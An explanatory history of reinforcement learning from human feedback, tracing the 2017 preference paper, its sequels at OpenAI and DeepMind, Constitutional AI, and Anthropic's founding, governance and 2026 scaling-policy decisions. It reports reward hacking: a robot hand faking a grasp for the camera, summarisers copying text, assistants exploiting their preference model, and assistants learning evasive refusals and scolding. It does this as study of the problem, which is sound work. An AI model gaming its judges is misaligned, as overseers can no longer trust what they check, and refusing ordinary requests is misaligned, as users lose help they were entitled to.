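# Where the authors of the 2017 human-preferences paper went, and what each move carried

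## The 2017 paper and its six authors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as it can. Somebody has to specify what earns the reward, which is easy for a video game that keeps a score but hard for scrambling an egg or giving a helpful answer. In RLHF, people look at pairs of behaviours and pick the one they prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its score serves as the reward. Since 2022, AI companies have used versions of this method to turn raw language models into chatbots.

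The practice of training AI systems on human preferences descends from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. They worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit in San Francisco, and DeepMind, the London laboratory of Google's parent company. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes how they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them access to a reward function, using people's choices between short video clips instead. Safety was part of their motive. A hand-written reward usually captures the intended behaviour only roughly, so a system can score very well on it while doing something nobody wanted. The six thought that a way to communicate real objectives to an agent would be a significant step towards alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

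Amodei and Brown later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Leike joined them there after working at OpenAI. Christiano founded a research non-profit, went into the US government and in September 2026 joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Legg stayed at DeepMind. How much of the method any of them took with them depends on what they had built together and how much of it was already public.

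### The authors

The preprint lists Christiano and Amodei under OpenAI, and Leike, Martic and Legg (a co-founder of DeepMind) under DeepMind. It gives no employer for Brown, only a private email address. In the 2017 NIPS proceedings, Christiano and colleagues list Brown at Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, with the footnote "Work done while at OpenAI." The team therefore had three members from OpenAI and three from DeepMind. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the result (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), divides the team in the same way.

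Who did what is harder to establish. DeepMind's announcement names the three people on each side but doesn't say what each of them did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) carries the names of Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, a colleague who was not one of the six. Later accounts give credit in general terms, often in texts written to introduce someone. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board, it cited his "foundational work" on RLHF and said he had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In its short profile *Dario Amodei*, the World Economic Forum calls Amodei "co-inventor" of the method.

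The six can be called inventors only with a qualification, because researchers had published work on fitting reward functions to human ratings and rankings for years before any of them took up the idea. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-workers from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and co-workers. Akrour's group had worked on small problems with hand-coded features, and Wilson's had used simulated answers in place of human ones. The six claimed novelty for the scale of their work, which involved deep neural networks, robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and real people with no expertise in the task. They added evidence that the approach works with modern systems, and a good deal of practical detail on how to make it work.

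Some of them had already worked on related problems. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which lists ways learning systems can go wrong, and Leike co-wrote a 2016 paper on agents that are penalized for observing their reward.

### How the method works

The system has two parts, each a deep neural network (or a small group of them). The policy decides what the agent does. The reward model scores what the agent did. Three processes run side by side:

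1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
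3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the agent carries on with the updated scores.

The six deliberately asked people to compare short clips instead of whole runs, which Akrour's group had used. With clips, the six gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time, and contractors typically answered in three to five seconds.

A formula connects scores to choices. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ for what the agent observes and does at step $t$, and $\hat r$ for the reward model's score of that step. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

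$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the sums are equal, the prediction is 50%. If the first clip's sum is higher by 1, it is $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the prediction is about 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings use a similar idea to turn a gap in points between two players into a chance of winning.

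Training then adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses it, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person chooses the other clip, the penalty is about 1.31, and training changes the scores more.

People also sometimes press the wrong button, even when the right answer is obvious. The six authors allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that an answer is random. In the example, the prediction falls from 73% to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or about 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. Without this allowance, one mistaken answer on a pair where the reward model was nearly certain would produce a very large penalty and could distort the scores of everything similar.

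The team trained several reward models on different samples of the data, averaged their scores, and asked the human to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, selecting pairs this way worked less well than choosing them at random.

The reinforcement-learning algorithm is interchangeable. Christiano and colleagues used one standard algorithm for the games and another for the robots, with nearly all the usual settings. The reward model, which learns the goal, is separate from the algorithm that learns how to reach it. This separation later made it possible to use reward models with language models as well as video games.

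### What the experiments found

Human labour was the limiting resource, because an agent may need thousands of hours of play and nobody can watch all of it. The main result was that people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues' conference abstract and DeepMind's announcement both give a lower figure, about 0.1%.

The first tests covered eight simulated robot tasks, each with a true reward that was hidden from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The team also ran the tests with simulated answers that always favoured the clip with more true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half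 as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did clearly better because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The evidence from real people is thin, because each human result is a single run and one of the authors did the labelling for two of the eight tasks.

The Atari games were harder. The team used seven games and 5,500 human comparisons per game, and measured success by the game score, which the agent could not see.

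| Game | Result against training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or nearly matched, with 3,300 simulated answers |
| Seaquest | Nearly matched with simulated answers, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | The same with simulated answers; with human answers the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially with simulated answers, never matched |
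| Enduro | Human answers beat the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car |

In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote more bluntly that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout". But agents reached 20 points in Breakout, and 50 with enough labels.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI reported that the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background. The task had no true reward to compare against, but the researchers spent two hours writing one by hand and got a less elegant flip. DeepMind's announcement mentions the backflip alongside feedback from non-experts, but the authors provided the labels for this and the other novel behaviours.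 The result is therefore good evidence that comparisons can specify a goal that is awkward to write down, but weaker evidence that a layperson could have specified it.

The team estimated that one Atari run cost about \$25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about \$36 in labour at the US minimum wage. At those prices, reducing the human labour further would soon stop being worthwhile, because the computing already cost nearly as much.

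When the team collected all the human feedback at the start of training, the reward model became unreliable because the agent later reached situations that nobody had judged. In Pong, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system earns the reward without doing what the reward was for. The six concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

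In the other failure, the people giving feedback were wrong, so continuing the feedback would not have helped. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Harder tasks have no such simple fix, and Christiano and Leike both went on to work on scalable oversight, which develops methods to help people judge AI work that is too hard or too long for them to check unaided.

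### The joint sequel of 2018

In 2017 Leike and colleagues called the work the first result of a collaboration and wrote that safety research "needs to be open and collaborative". OpenAI said that it and DeepMind planned to continue working together. They did, with a partly different team. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had four authors from DeepMind (Borja Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Legg) and two from OpenAI (Geoffrey Irving and Amodei). Christiano and Brown were not authors, and Martic appears only in the acknowledgements.

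The sequel addressed two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. Each comparison conveys so little that a person can provide only a few hundred bits of information an hour. An agent that explores at random may also never do anything worth comparing. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must get through a long sequence of hazards before scoring. Ibarz and colleagues therefore started from recordings of an expert human player. The agent first imitated the expert, then improved on the imitation using a reward model trained on comparisons, as before.

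They tested this on nine games with up to 6,800 labels per run, mostly simulated. With about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and it exceeded human performance in Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Real annotators did worse than simulated ones in several games. They tended to reward an agent for heading in a promising direction, and the agent then got stuck repeating the rewarded movement.

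The sequel also tested the 2017 warning about stale feedback more strictly. The researchers froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The frozen model was not significantly better in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Persistent reward hacking appeared only with frozen models, so the researchers judged that keeping a human in the loop was an effective defence, at least in Atari games.

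The team dropped the 2017 method of choosing pairs by disagreement among reward models, because it was slower than choosing at random and no better. They also replaced the reinforcement-learning algorithm with one from a different family, with comparable success. In 2018, Leike and others at DeepMind also wrote up a wider research agenda around reward models.

### From games to language

OpenAI then applied the method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had eight authors, all at OpenAI: Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Brown (back from Google), Alec Radford, Amodei, Christiano and Irving. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. A person now read four possible continuations of a text and picked the best. The reward model began as a copy of the language model with a new output layer, so it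 started with what the language model had already learned about text.

Text brought a new danger. A language model that chases a reward freely will drift into strings that score well and mean nothing. The remedy was a penalty for straying from the original model:

$$\text{adjusted reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \, \bigl[ \ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \rho(y \mid x) \bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\rho$ is the original language model and $\pi$ is the one being trained. If training has made a response $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as likely as it was originally, the response loses $\beta$ points. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\rho$. Natasha Jaques and co-workers had used the same kind of constraint before.

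The method needed little data to change a model's style. Labellers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was a cheerful tone, and 86% when it was vivid description. They also preferred the human-trained model's continuations 77% of the time to those of a model trained with an automatic sentiment classifier instead of people.

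With 60,000 labels, the summarisation models became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers". They lifted whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. They also preferred a baseline that just copied the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summaries. Copying is an easy way to be accurate and is quick to check, so labellers in a hurry may have rewarded it. As with the grasping robot, the system had satisfied its judges without doing what the researchers intended, and they acknowledged "a mismatch between the notion of quality we wanted" and what the labellers measured.

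*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tried to fix this, largely by managing labellers better. Its nine authors were Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss, Radford, Amodei and Christiano, who led the team. They wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

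They also moved slightly away from the 2017 principle of continuous feedback. Ziegler's team had found that when labelling and training ran at the same time, the system was hard to debug and label quality was even harder to control. The new team sent comparisons out in large batches, retrained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, trained the language model against it, and could then repeat the cycle. They used the 2017 formula, but with a single score for a whole summary instead of a sum over the steps of a clip.

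The results were much stronger. Using 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. The trained models wrote longer summaries, which raised their scores somewhat, but after a correction for length people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Without any training on news, the models also wrote summaries of news articles that were nearly as good as the human-written reference summaries.

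Of the original six, only Amodei is an author of all four papers. Christiano is on every one except the Atari sequel, and Brown is on the first of the two language papers. None of the six who were at DeepMind is on either language paper. So by September 2020, the members of the group with direct experience of using the method on language models were Christiano, Amodei and Brown, who were all at OpenAI when they did the work. People elsewhere could learn from that work too, because Ziegler's team had released code and some of its labels, and Stiennon's released the full set of comparisons.

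### Posts from 2017 to December 2026

Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a staff chart for The Information, says all seven Anthropic co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, while NeuronFeed's short profile *Tom Brown* gives 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms Amodei's current post. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had left OpenAI. Christiano (2026) announced his board seat on September 9 in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*.

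| Author | Posts |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2017–2021; Alignment Research Center, founder, 2021; US AI Safety Institute, from 2024 (since June 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation); OpenAI Foundation board, from September 2026 |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind, until joining OpenAI; OpenAI, 2021–May 2024; Anthropic, from 2024 |
| Tom Brown | OpenAI, until 2017; Google Brain, 2017; OpenAI again, by September 2019 and until 2020 or 2021; Anthropic, co-founder, from 2021 |
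| Miljan Martic | DeepMind, 2017 |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind, throughout |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, until 2020 or 2021; Anthropic, co-founder and chief executive, from 2021 |

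## Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI and co-founds Anthropic, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI (2020) announced on December 29 that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had worked on GPT-2 and its 2020 successor, GPT-3, and had set OpenAI's research direction with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. OpenAI wrote that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship with them.

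Anthropic's seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Daniela Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, according to Fortune (2025). Nearly a dozen people left OpenAI with the two Amodeis, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima.

Few of Anthropic's founders had published on preference training. Eleven people wrote OpenAI's two papers applying the method to language, and only Amodei and Brown became founders. The nine people who wrote the 2020 summarisation paper had learned how to instruct and monitor labellers, but only Amodei among them co-founded Anthropic. Christiano, who led that team, left separately in 2021 to start his own organisation. The founders' expertise was mostly in other areas. Kaplan and McCandlish had studied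 how language models improve with size, Olah had studied how to interpret what happens inside them, and Clark had run policy.

### Why they left

Neither side mentioned a quarrel in the 2020 announcement. Amodei had told colleagues that everyone shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. His later accounts are much harsher. The Decoder reports him saying that he left because he had lost trust in the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, quoted by Business Today (2026), he said he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust. The usual short explanation is that he thought OpenAI wasn't paying enough attention to safety, which *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives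 as part of the reason.

The distrust can be tied to a specific event, Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's charter included a "merge and assist" clause, under which it would stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first, and help it instead. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker published an investigation that drew on memos by Amodei and Sutskever. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they described the material as an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with keeping the merge-and-assist clause at the top, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block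 any merger. Tech Brew summarises Amodei's notes in the same way. The veto meant that OpenAI could no longer be sure of keeping its promise.

The deal can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei stayed for another year and a half and asked for a promotion during that time. Hagey and Jin quote a November 2019 email in which Altman told the board that Amodei would become vice president, report directly to Altman and get the same publicity as the co-founders Sutskever and Greg Brockman. In return, Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in.

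Hagey and Jin, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies, describe many quarrels about power and credit as well as safety. Amodei considered resigning in 2017 when Brockman suggested selling AGI to governments, including Russia's and China's. In 2018 he agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed this pact to The New Yorker, though Brockman called it informal. Later the Amodeis kept Brockman off the language-model project. In 2020 Altman accused them of organising complaints to the board and named another executive as his source. When she said she knew nothing about it, Altman denied having said so. By the end, Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board and didn't have to work with Brockman.

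There was also a dispute about commercial direction. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies such as OpenAI, which expect to do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with AI's dangers and opportunities. He put the ideal mix at 75% public good and 25% market. This fits OpenAI's announcement about the new project at the time.

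People still dispute how much each of these causes mattered. Much of the detail comes from Amodei's own notes or from unnamed people close to one leader or the other. The motives are also hard to separate, because a demand to bypass the chief executive is a bid for power, but also what someone would ask for if they didn't trust the chief executive with safety. Sutskever has since testified under oath, but his testimony about Anthropic concerns 2023. He said that after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI, according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The merger could have put Amodei in charge of both. This suggests that he objected more to the people running OpenAI than to the organisation itself.

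### The helpful and harmless assistant

Anthropic returned to preference training within about a year. Yuntao Bai, Andy Jones, Kamal Ndousse and colleagues, including Amodei and Brown, described the result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained a model to hold whole conversations on any subject the user chose, whereas the earlier language work had dealt with single outputs such as summaries.

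Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with a task, picked the more helpful and honest reply, and continued the conversation from it. In separate "red-teaming" conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one. The workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's closely managed summarisation project.

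The team gathered the comparisons in three batches, each with better models than the last:

| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A 52-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its own behaviour under a helpful prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, with an early reward model picking its best replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

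Feedback for the third batch was collected while the agent learned, as in 2017, this time at a weekly pace. This improved the models, partly because people were now comparing replies of a quality that was rare in the earlier data.

Anthropic calls its reward model a preference model. Bai and colleagues trained it in three stages: first as an ordinary language model, then on millions of ready-made comparisons from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers, and finally on crowdworkers' choices. The second stage reduced the number of comparisons needed from crowdworkers. The formula is the one from the 2017 paper, with a single score for each reply.

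Reinforcement learning then raised the score, with a penalty for diverging from the original model, as in OpenAI's 2019 work. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than a tenth of a point from the score. The team thought it might be unnecessary.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained on only one kind of comparison did worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful. Training on both kinds worked, and large models handled the mixture better than small ones. But the assistants often learned to be evasive, since refusing is an easy way to be harmless.

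The researchers also tested whether the training reduced the models' general ability. Small models did worse on standard language tests afterward. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the tests included no examples and about the same when they included a few, so a company training large models had little commercial reason to avoid the method.

To check for reward hacking, the team split the comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and optimised the assistant against one of them. At first the assistant's scores rose on both models. Later they rose only on the model it was trained against, which means the assistant had begun to exploit that model's mistakes. With larger preference models, this took longer to happen. The 2018 Atari researchers had seen the same failure when they froze a reward model.

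### Constitutional AI

Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, by Bai, Saurav Kadavath, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic, described a way to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmlessness. People write a short list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge responses. The team wanted to save labour and train an assistant that wasn't evasive. They also wanted to put the aims of training in a form that people could read, because nobody can tell from tens of thousands of individual choices what the people making them had in common.

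The procedure starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless.

1. The researchers give it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, and it usually obliges.
2. They draw one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise its reply in that light, for example by pointing out anything illegal or harmful.
3. They ask it to rewrite the reply to fix those problems. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to four times.
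4. A fresh language model learns to imitate the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The new model writes two replies to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model reads both, together with a random principle, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better.
6. These answers, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a preference model. Reinforcement learning against it proceeds as before.

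In step 5 the feedback model's uncertainty is useful. If it gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.2 (the rest going to other words), the label is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2} = 0.75$$

and the preference model learns to predict 75% instead of a flat win for A. When the researchers let the feedback model reason in writing first, its answers became nearly certain and training suffered, so they limited the labels to between 40% and 60%.

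The researchers trained the final preference model on about 183,000 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than earlier RLHF models that were equally helpful. It almost never dodged a question, and it typically explained why it objected to a request. Some of the gain may come from the instructions, because the researchers now asked workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The largest model's revisions were about as harmless without the written criticisms in step 2.

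Constitutional AI removed the need for a person to judge each potentially harmful reply, but its second half otherwise follows the 2017 training loop. People still chose the principles, in a fairly ad hoc way. Reward hacking still occurred with an AI as the judge. Assistants trained for too long scolded users or ended their replies with stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for.

### What Anthropic uses now

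In 2023 Anthropic published the principles behind Claude, its commercial assistant. Some came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from rules DeepMind had written for its own chatbot. According to the 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic still used human feedback alongside the newer technique, Constitutional AI, and also trained the model to have particular character traits.

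In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the constitution's list of separate principles with a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why. The company uses it at several stages of training and has Claude write training material based on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, includes a plan to have AI search the company's development records for training data or processes that are inconsistent with the constitution.

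In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether explaining the reasons for good behaviour works better than training the behaviour directly. Using older Claude models, they found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on the test but not on separate audits, a difficulty familiar from the preference experiments. The new remedy relies on written explanations that neither the 2017 paper nor its successors at OpenAI had used.

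### The benefit corporation and the Trust

Amodei's group had complained about how OpenAI was run, and it gave its own company a different legal structure. In 2020, OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a capped-profit company. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. In its October 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement is a weak constraint on its own, because the law leaves the balancing to the directors and only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over it.

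Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose first trustees in 2023 included Christiano. The trust has no financial stake in the company, but it holds a special class of shares that can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The shares carry no economic rights and no vote on other stockholder matters.

The October filing gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. This may reassure someone who worries about investors, but it gives less protection against the problem the founders reported at OpenAI, a chief executive they couldn't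 trust.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It matched levels of dangerous capability with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. For example, an AI that could greatly help terrorists build a biological weapon would need strong filters on its answers and strong protection against theft.

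Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It also introduces Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models every three to six months, and a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

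Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were rather negative at first and became more favourable. They accept that the old promise was never absolute, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals did without them, and that the promise gave the company a reason to avoid admitting it had reached a threshold with burdensome requirements. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report that the danger is serious will not cause as much alarm as a pause would have. The company also sets its own goals and largely grades its own progress.

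Anthropic's policy still includes some commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It must also delay if all its rivals at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. The first commitment partly resembles the clause Amodei had defended in OpenAI's charter, because both tie a company's willingness to hold back to its position in the race. But OpenAI was supposed to help the leader if it fell behind, while Anthropic has to slow down when it is ahead.

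Anthropic must brief the Trust's trustees regularly. The trustees can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund add that the trustees and the board must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those others are already creating.

### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if two years' normal progress happens in one, plausibly in large part because of automation. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined yearly gain is 9 times. Meeting the second condition would then take a gain of about $9 \times 9 = 81$ times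 in one year. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) compared the successive filings in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the first, on October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. In the third, it based its decision on expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress, not on anything observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two judgements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes.

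Outsiders had some reason to think the admission was late. In August, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluation group METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. Readers can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

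Meeting the threshold required Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, keep and search comprehensive logs of its AI development, examine its models' tendencies systematically, and publish the results subject to outside review. It did not require the company to stop. Before February, Anthropic could have gone ahead without the required safeguards only by breaking a promise to pause or invoking the footnote.

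Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model anyway, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and the quality of its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also started waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

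The delay is some evidence that the company will give up speed without being forced to, though how much is less clear. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training in the meantime. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.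 Investors do not seem to have minded the delay, since Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

### Whether a safety-minded rival sped up the race

Critics argue that Amodei and his colleagues made the danger worse by founding another frontier lab, because a new competitor attracts money and talent that might not otherwise have gone into AI and gives the other labs a reason to hurry. The founders were aware of the risk. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

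The most direct evidence for the criticism concerns OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders did so partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If this is right, Anthropic helped start the commercial race with a product it was holding back. But OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, so a chatbot would probably have come out soon anyway.

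Anthropic's early restraint did not last. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach describes the company five years after its founding as one of the most aggressive developers at the frontier. In Anthropic's October 2026 filing, Mowshowitz counts \$141 billion raised and roughly \$800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. He describes its central business plan as using AI to improve AI, a process Amodei now wants to slow. The company was planned as three-quarters public good and one-quarter market, but it now needs enormous revenue to pay for its research.

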